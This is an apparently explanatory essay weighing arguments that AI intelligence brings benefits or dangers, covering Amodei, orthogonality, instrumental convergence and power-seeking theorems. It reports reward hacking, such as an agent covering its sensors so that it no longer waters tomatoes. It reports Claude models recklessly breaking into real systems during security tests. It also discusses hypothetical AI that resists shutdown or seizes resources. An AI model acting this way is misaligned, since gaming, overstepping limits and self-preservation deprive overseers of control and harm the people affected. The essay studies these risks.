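Suppose a research project takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would finish in just over six years. Any further increase in speed could save at most another two weeks. To finish much sooner, the AI would have to get by with fewer experiments or invent quicker ones. Amodei expects this to happen eventually, for example if researchers learn to test in cell cultures what they now have to test in animals.

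Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology because a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of its progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for people to realise they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time.

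The CRISPR example is weaker evidence than it looks because we remember the neglected idea that worked, but not the many others that seemed just as promising and would have led nowhere. By contrast, a reader in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, objects that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. Amodei partly agrees, since he treats only physical laws as absolute. He and the reader disagree about how much the remaining limits would hold back a far more intelligent system.

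Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. The best systems now meet parts of his definition. They prove famous theorems, and Genewein and colleagues report that AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But on the Remote Labor Index, the leading agent's work matched a professional's in only about two freelance projects in five. Amodei's definition requires a system to surpass the most capable people at everything they do on a computer, and such a system would do much better. His forecasts of a 95 per cent fall in cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan are for the years after such a system exists, so nobody can check them yet.

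### Proofs and clinical trials

Most of the limits on Amodei's list do not apply to mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture implies a very tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a group of independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers had confirmed the proof.

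*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The scarce input was thinking, and AI supplied much of it, though a person still contributed a good deal. Nobody had to grow cells, collect measurements or obtain a regulator's approval.

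Whether they reached the goal depends on how we describe it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they can't yet explain why.

Checking a result takes longer in medicine. Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* that a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval, had begun on 9 September 2026. The trial is testing rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that the company found with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Checking the proof took a day because every step was already in the file, but doctors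 have to follow patients for several years to learn how they fare.

Amodei argues that better drugs would shorten this wait. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, and distinguishing such a small benefit from chance takes a large study. In a standard trial, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect. A trial that needs 1,600 patients to detect one drug's benefit would need only about 100 for a drug with four times the benefit. Regulators also move faster when a treatment clearly works, as they did in approving the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months.

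This is a good reason to expect more intelligence to speed up trials of very effective drugs. Intelligence helps less with ageing, because results take decades to appear unless researchers find reliable early signs. Genewein and colleagues warn that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate. Rentosertib is only one drug, and we can't yet tell from its trial whether AI finds better medicines or just finds candidates sooner.

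### Ability and power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes being asked what intelligence is and answering that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, closely followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined power. A president gets things done because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and an AI doesn't acquire that kind of authority by becoming excellent at coding.

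As with wealth, we can deal with this by comparing people with the same resources, such as two politicians in the same office. One of Patel's readers asks whether Trump would achieve his goals more effectively with ten more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader argues that intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent.

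Comparing agents with equal resources solves the problem with the definition, but it doesn't complete the argument for benefits. Greater ability lets an agent reach more goals with given resources, but doesn't guarantee that it will have those resources. An AI might plan a vaccination campaign better than any health minister, but the plan won't save anyone until someone with staff, money and public trust carries it out.

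Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this distinction central in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and hold that people gained it through technology, not biological improvements. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that AI is one such technology, so progress in AI also increases what people can do. They note that someone brought from the prehistoric savannah to the present could not forecast an election, although their brain would be much like ours.

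In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more discoveries to build on, not because he was smarter. By their rough estimate, the scientific revolution increased the scale of the world economy 10,000-fold, even though people had the same brains as hunter-gatherers.

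In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes cases where intelligence without culture failed. In 1861, the explorers Burke and Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior and began eating a fern called nardoo. Local people ate it regularly, but they prepared it in a way that removed most of a substance that destroys vitamin B1. The explorers didn't fully follow this method, grew weaker however much they ate, and died. The method worked without any individual having to understand the chemistry, because people had refined and passed on such methods over generations.

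The first premise is therefore more accurate if it refers to societies instead of individuals. This doesn't refute the argument, since a goal-based definition can treat a society as one agent. AI may even have an advantage in building a culture. Another of Patel's readers points out that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share what it knows with the copies. Language models also start with much of what people have written down. But written knowledge doesn't give them a working hospital or a population that trusts its doctors, and we don't know how much human success depended on such things.

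Even useful inventions can take a long time to change what people do. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Developers create a capability and turn it into a product, then users learn to work with it, and finally organisations and laws adapt. AI progress directly speeds up only the first two. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost. In 2025, nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on a given day. That changed when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose a model automatically, so a better product can remove some of the delay in the later stages. Air traffic control is a stronger example of slow adoption, because better software cannot by itself make a government replace the old system.

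### Planning in an unpredictable world

The benefits may also depend on how far ahead intelligence can plan. Barak and Edelman accept that AI may become far better than people at processing information, but they expect the advantage to shrink as plans reach further into the future. They compare a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers with one that AI runs entirely. They think an AI engineer would be much more useful than an unaided human one, but an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage.

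Their reason is chaos, the tendency of small differences to grow until they dominate the result. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day. After ten days it is 1,024 times as large, so measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend useful forecasts by only about ten days. Far enough ahead, a sophisticated model does no better than a simple average of past weather.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Most people learn as children to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so greater intelligence can't improve their results. At chess, people are far from the best possible play. In pinball, nobody can predict where the ball will go after more than a few bounces, however intelligent they are. How much greater intelligence would help with a real task depends on which game the task resembles.

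Barak and Edelman argue that leadership resembles chess less than engineering does, and they cite test scores from the Swedish army as evidence. Doctors scored 7.4 on average, economists 7.0, mayors 6.2 and heads of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7. They argue that leaders would have come from the very top of the range if long-range strategy depended heavily on processing information. But in the same data, company heads' scores rise with company size, from 5.8 at the smallest firms, so intelligence seems to be of some use to a chief executive. AI Impacts adds that companies may have to trade intelligence against other qualities, such as charisma, when they choose a leader. It concludes that chaos makes the advantage of a more intelligent system smaller than we might think, but that nobody has shown this advantage to be close to zero.

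A planner also doesn't need to predict everything it will face. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that people cope with the weather partly by preparing for whatever happens, and that an expert pinball player keeps the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. A driver can set out for Lyon without knowing which roads will be shut. A long plan can consist of many short ones, with corrections in between. An AI that corrects its course faster and more often would have an advantage that Barak and Edelman's argument leaves out.

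Forecasting contests offer a partial test. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They expected good forecasters to be close to the minimum possible error already. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, down from 20 points a year earlier. AI systems also took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

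These results could mean that the bots have reached the same ceiling as the professionals, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or that they are just passing the human level as they improve. The ceiling becomes the better explanation if the bots remain level with the professionals for several more seasons while the underlying models improve, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction fails if the bots pull ahead. The contests provide less evidence about Barak and Edelman's claim, because the questions resolved within months. Testing that claim would require comparing bots with people on questions that take different lengths of time to resolve, to see whether the bots' relative performance falls as the time increases.

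Even if Barak and Edelman are right, AI could bring many of the benefits people hope for. They expect AI to be powerful at work such as designing a bridge or writing software, which they count as short-term goals because people can evaluate the result on its own merits. One of their readers objects that science needs long plans too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, when it was far from obvious that the approach would succeed, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. But a research programme like that, unlike many strategies for governing a country, produces papers and proofs that others can check along the way.

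### Whose goals

None of this determines whether people will share the goals that AI reaches. Amodei considers what the world might look like "if everything goes right". When he lists human constraints on AI, he says that an aligned AI, one whose aims fit what people want, would not want to break laws or harm anyone. He leaves unaligned AI to the discussion of risks. His forecast of benefits thus assumes the last premise without trying to prove it. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on risks, starts from the same definition of powerful AI. Both forecasts involve the same abilities, and much of the difference between them comes from the goals those abilities serve.

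Users' goals conflict even when every AI does exactly what its user wants. If both sides in a lawsuit get better AI lawyers, one side still loses. Narayanan and Kapoor find that competition in legal services and scientific research is often so strong that productivity gains feed an arms race instead of benefiting society. Each user may reach more of their immediate goals, such as filing a longer brief or publishing another paper, while the rest of society gains little.

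One patient's recovery doesn't require another's illness, which is why Amodei is more confident about AI's benefits for health than for peace. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy, since it can help both sides in a conflict and may give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance.

Historically, the gains from greater ability have also been uneven. Patel mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while inventors like him helped Britain build a global empire. Britain reached more of its goals, but many of the people it ruled did not share those goals. National success is therefore poor evidence that greater ability serves everyone.

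People may share a goal and still not benefit when it is achieved, because they can't afford the result. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Amodei's "dream scenario" is for poor countries' economies to grow by 20 per cent a year, which would turn $2,000 into about $12,400 after a decade. He stresses that this will not happen by default. He suggests that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years if governments, charities and AI companies make a huge effort.

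The last premise doesn't follow from a goal-based definition, which deliberately leaves the goal unspecified. If the definition were changed so that only a system with good goals that benefits people counted as intelligent, the last premise would be true by definition. But the claim that machines can surpass us would then need new evidence, because people supply the goal in most current tests. An argument equivocates if it uses the neutral sense of "intelligence" to show that machines are improving and the sense that includes good goals to show that we will like the results.

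Russell avoids this by treating the last premise as something engineers have to bring about. In *Human Compatible*, he proposes building beneficial machines, which he defines as machines whose actions we can expect to achieve our objectives. This definition specifies whose goals should count, though "our" covers billions of people who want different things.

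## The argument from intelligence to danger

The argument that AI is dangerous starts where the argument for benefits is weakest, with the premise that machines will reach goals people share. By a goal-based definition, a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have a goal that is terrible for people. The argument has five premises, and the definition supports only some of them:

| Premise | Support |
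|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence is skill at reaching goals, whatever they are | The definition |
| 2. High intelligence doesn't ensure good goals | Mostly the definition |
| 3. Most goals give a system reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Partly the definition, which measures skill at finding useful means, and partly facts about the system's goal and situation |
| 4. Training doesn't reliably give AI the goals its developers intend | Evidence about training |
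| 5. AI could become able to get its way against human opposition | Evidence about capabilities |

If all five are true, a very capable AI may work against people, and they may be unable to stop it.

### Intelligence can serve any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to be something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". These skills are useful whatever the end is. His orthogonality thesis therefore holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

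Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his own pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Bostrom can accept Parfit's view that this preference is irrational. The man could still be very good at getting what he wants, for example by persuading dentists to see him on Tuesdays, and that would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Someone who thinks intelligence includes having sensible goals will reject Bostrom's thesis, but mostly because they use the word differently.

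In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, partly by pointing to AIXI, whose equations work with whatever rewards the environment supplies. AIXI is only a theoretical agent, so he also argues that physically possible superintelligent agents could have essentially arbitrary goals.

All this concerns what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or one that respects people. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that the case for worrying about AI often moves from this theoretical possibility to a claim about how likely hostile AI is. The objection is fair, because something can be possible and still very unlikely.

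*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a complete separation between intelligence and values is unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Bostrom, by contrast, expects an intelligent alien to care about food, injury and perhaps its offspring because it evolved, but says an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Language models fit neither description well, because they didn't evolve but learned from the writing of people who did. In 2012, Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that cared only about calculating pi than one with human-like values. That is less obvious now that developers begin by training models on human text.

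### Different goals, similar steps

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. He lists staying in operation, keeping their present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee. Nobody has to program it to protect itself, because it can't fetch the coffee if it stops working.

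The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described such tendencies in 2008 as "basic drives" that advanced AI systems would have unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading. People file tax returns without any drive to do so, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with most of what they do want. Similarly, an AI could avoid shutdown without fearing death.

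An agent with a modest goal may still demand a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that it counted correctly. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount raises its probability of success by 0.0009 and the second by 0.00009. Later gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, so if recounting carries no penalty and the agent has nothing better to do, it will never stop. If each recount carries a penalty equivalent to losing 0.00005 of that probability, it will stop after two. A small penalty therefore solves the problem in this example, provided that developers can get the agent to care about it.

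Convergence also depends on an agent's circumstances. Bostrom notes that an agent may gain little by collecting raw materials if it lacks the technology to make something useful from them, and may not need to become smarter if it can get reliable expert advice. He is most confident about convergence in a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which could acquire resources easily and find a use for almost any amount.

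Russell uses King Midas to explain why this matters even if people choose the machine's goal. Midas got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold, but that included his food. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it has given every living person several tumours, because this is the fastest way to test millions of possible drugs. The goal was good, but it left out nearly everything else people care about, and the system was capable enough for that omission to cause harm.

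### The goals that training produces

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on a difference between prediction and steering: as AIs improve, their predictions converge, but the outcomes they steer toward need not. The book adds that there is no simple test of how far an AI is trying to steer where people want that the AI could not game. Developers can check a weather forecast against the weather. To judge whether an AI doctor is aiming at its patients' good, they can score only what they observe, such as how satisfied patients say they are, and the AI could raise that score by flattering them.

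Small-scale versions of this problem are common. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes but was rewarded when few looked dry to it. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another system was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of part of the red brick, so it learned to turn the brick instead.

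An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys. It also learned to collect keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop trees as fast as possible where there were many, then destroyed the forest in places with fewer trees.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks reinforcement learning gives orthogonality some practical support. Developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, even one that makes no sense to us, as when a video game program collects points by going in circles forever. Dung treats the reward as the system's goal, which is doubtful because, as Levine warns, systems often don't adopt the reward as their goal. But if training can produce some other goal, that is a further reason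 to accept the fourth premise. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of complex real-world tasks from any reward whatsoever.

Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong to some degree, but doubts that it goes wrong badly enough to cause a catastrophe. He argues that many of the examples of training going wrong involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a great deal about what people mean. He gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. GPT-4o answered no, gave the right moral reasons, and also explained why hoarding keys would be a mistake.

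A model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of what it will do. GPT-OSS-20B could presumably have explained that a key is useless when there is no door, but it still sometimes picked one up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four more serious cases, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

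These models were pursuing goals that testers had assigned, and nothing suggests that they wanted power. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. We can't calculate a failure rate from this, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to break into anything. The incidents show that a model with a good grasp of ethics can pursue a task further than anyone intended, but not that training gives models lasting goals that conflict with ours.

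### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control assumes something like human intelligence, only greater, while the claim that it could have any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

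Müller and Cannon point out that Go programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence but threaten nobody, because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to look beyond the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can realise this couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that can think like the general seems able to question its goals.

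The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the Go program could consider all these thoughts without accepting them. Greater intelligence, for example, makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, even though it can consider the idea. Häggström thinks a machine that measures value only in Go victories would find the claim that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal, just as false. This assumes that the machine must define "bad" by its own goal. That seems wrong, since a burglar can understand what his victims mean by the word. Häggström's better, second answer is that if "bad" means causing more suffering than pleasure, the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and still not care.

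Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead needs some standard for comparing the two goals. Its present standard is the number of paperclips, so it should usually keep its present goal. In one exception he imagines, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other machine will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser will then change its goal, because doing so results in more paperclips.

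Dung makes a similar reply. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in doing what they recommend, just as some people seem to know what is right without being moved by it. People do revise their deepest goals, though. Bostrom himself gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as hunger and the need for oxygen, which we never revise. This is hard to reconcile with hunger strikes. More plausibly, he also suggests that AI systems may differ from people because training sets their goals separately from their reasoning.

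Häggström concedes that the argument would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them would act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Its parts have respectable support. Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the nature of morality, in which 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards a necessary link between moral judgement and motivation.

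But Dung argues that even the strong version of this link would not protect us. Suppose a machine announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone. Philosophers who believe in the link would say that the machine's moral judgement was not sincere, not that the killing was impossible. A perfectly moral machine might not spare us either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's worry that if pleasure is all that matters, such a machine might convert our bodies into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

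Müller and Cannon are right that a machine able to outwit humanity could also think about its goals. Their objection still fails logically, because the argument can use the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout, as long as the machine can pursue its ends across a wide enough range of situations. What real systems would do after reflecting on their goals is still an open question. Häggström, building on a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. Orthogonality implies that it could settle almost anywhere, while the Moral Realism Tall Order allows only one place. If there are a few places where it could settle, developers would need to start the AI near a good one.

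### Pinker on motives

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fears of AI confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that the goals come from elsewhere. He concludes that superhuman intelligence alone would not make a robot want to enslave anyone.

This restates the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom could agree with all of it, and he gives a similar warning against projecting human desires onto machines. One example, which he borrows from Yudkowsky, is old science-fiction magazine covers that show a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have assumed that a giant insect would find her attractive.

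Pinker disputes the later premises. He is right that intelligence alone gives a machine no wish to dominate, and a system with no goal of its own has no reason to resist being switched off. But instrumental convergence requires only a goal that more resources or time would help achieve, not a desire for power, and companies build agents to pursue goals.

Pinker also holds that working out what a person means by a request is part of intelligence, so a brilliant machine wouldn't make Midas's mistake. This is a good reason to expect fewer misunderstandings, but it doesn't show that the machine would do what the person meant. By Pinker's own distinction, understanding what someone wants is different from wanting it too.

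### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents reach a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

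Some researchers have tried to support convergence with mathematics. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines two of the best-known attempts. In the first, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) defined the power of a position s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s) is the most reward an agent could collect from s onwards, and γ is how much each round counts compared with the one before. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have.

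Suppose the reward for each place is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, 0.5. An agent in a corridor that leads to three rooms can stay in the one with the highest reward, so its power is the average of the highest of three random numbers, 0.75. If only the final place matters, shutdown beats all three rooms for a quarter of the possible rewards. Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind and conjectured that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

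Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. With ten such states, the entrance to Dreamland has a power of about 0.91, and the best final state is in Dreamland for ten-thirteenths of possible rewards. If we trust this counting, we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. We might instead think that a sophisticated agent would treat all ten states as much the same, but in that case counting states was never a good guide to what it would do.

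Optimization power has a similar weakness, since its scores depend on how someone lists the possible outcomes. Thorstad adds that a person who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Three of these four options are bad, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

The second attempt, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015), divides the universe into regions. If ruining the region where people live would lower an agent's utility by at most 5 units, and using that region's resources elsewhere would raise it by 8, the agent will strip the region. Thorstad answers that designers choose how much utility the agent loses when the region is ruined. If they set the loss at 1,000 units, the agent will leave the region alone, and may even bring resources into it.

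Thorstad shows that the theorems don't establish a danger by themselves, because they provide little information about which goals designers will produce. This objection doesn't defeat the informal argument, since the coffee robot's reason to stay on doesn't depend on counting states. A weaker claim than Thorstad's third is also enough for the informal argument. In the version he discusses, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith claims only that "some" misaligned systems will seek power over people, and one sufficiently capable system might be enough to create the danger. But anyone who relies on this reply must give evidence that developers will build such a system, and no theorem about most possible goals can provide it.

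### What the evidence about current models shows

A goal-based definition makes orthogonality easy to state, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular model has a dangerous goal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats ability and goals separately. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The first claim is about capacity, and the other two are mostly about what the models would do with it.

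In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case as it stood in July. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

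The review therefore gives a reason to doubt that the fifth premise was true of those models, but little reason to reject the fourth. If the models were safe because their capabilities were limited, that should be expected to change. At the pace that Kinniment and colleagues measured, the length of software tasks that public models can finish would have grown by a factor of about two and a half between mid-July and early December. They also report that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which is a problem for a safety case that depends on measuring them.

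A longer time horizon doesn't mean that a model could overpower anyone, but automated research could lead to a more capable model sooner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, and finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for such research.

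### Dangers that need no machine goals

Several serious dangers don't depend on premises two to four. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. The argument from intelligence to danger covers only misalignment, in which an AI pursues something its developers didn't intend.

In misuse, the harmful goal is the user's, such as designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid, and the system may do exactly what the user wants. Capability still matters because a more capable system lets one person do what used to take a team of experts. But making AI follow its user's goals more faithfully would not reduce this danger, and could increase it. Müller and Cannon also think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

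Systemic risks come from the combined effects of many people using AI, and they can arise without any single system misbehaving. Grey and Segerie count among them mass unemployment, the concentration of power, and "enfeeblement", in which people lose abilities because they rely on AI for them. Suppose hospitals let software check every prescription for twenty years. The software works well, so pharmacists stop practising the calculations and colleges stop teaching them. When the software fails, nobody notices the wrong doses. This happens even though the software has no goal that conflicts with the patients' goals and each hospital's decision to trust it was reasonable.

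*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts decisive risks with accumulative ones and notes that the usual view of risk from superintelligence often depends on orthogonality and instrumental convergence. People could gradually come to rely on AI even if both theses were false, and that reliance could make misalignment harder to correct. If hospitals, banks and power companies can't operate without an AI system, people may keep it running after they find a fault in its goals, even if it doesn't resist being switched off.
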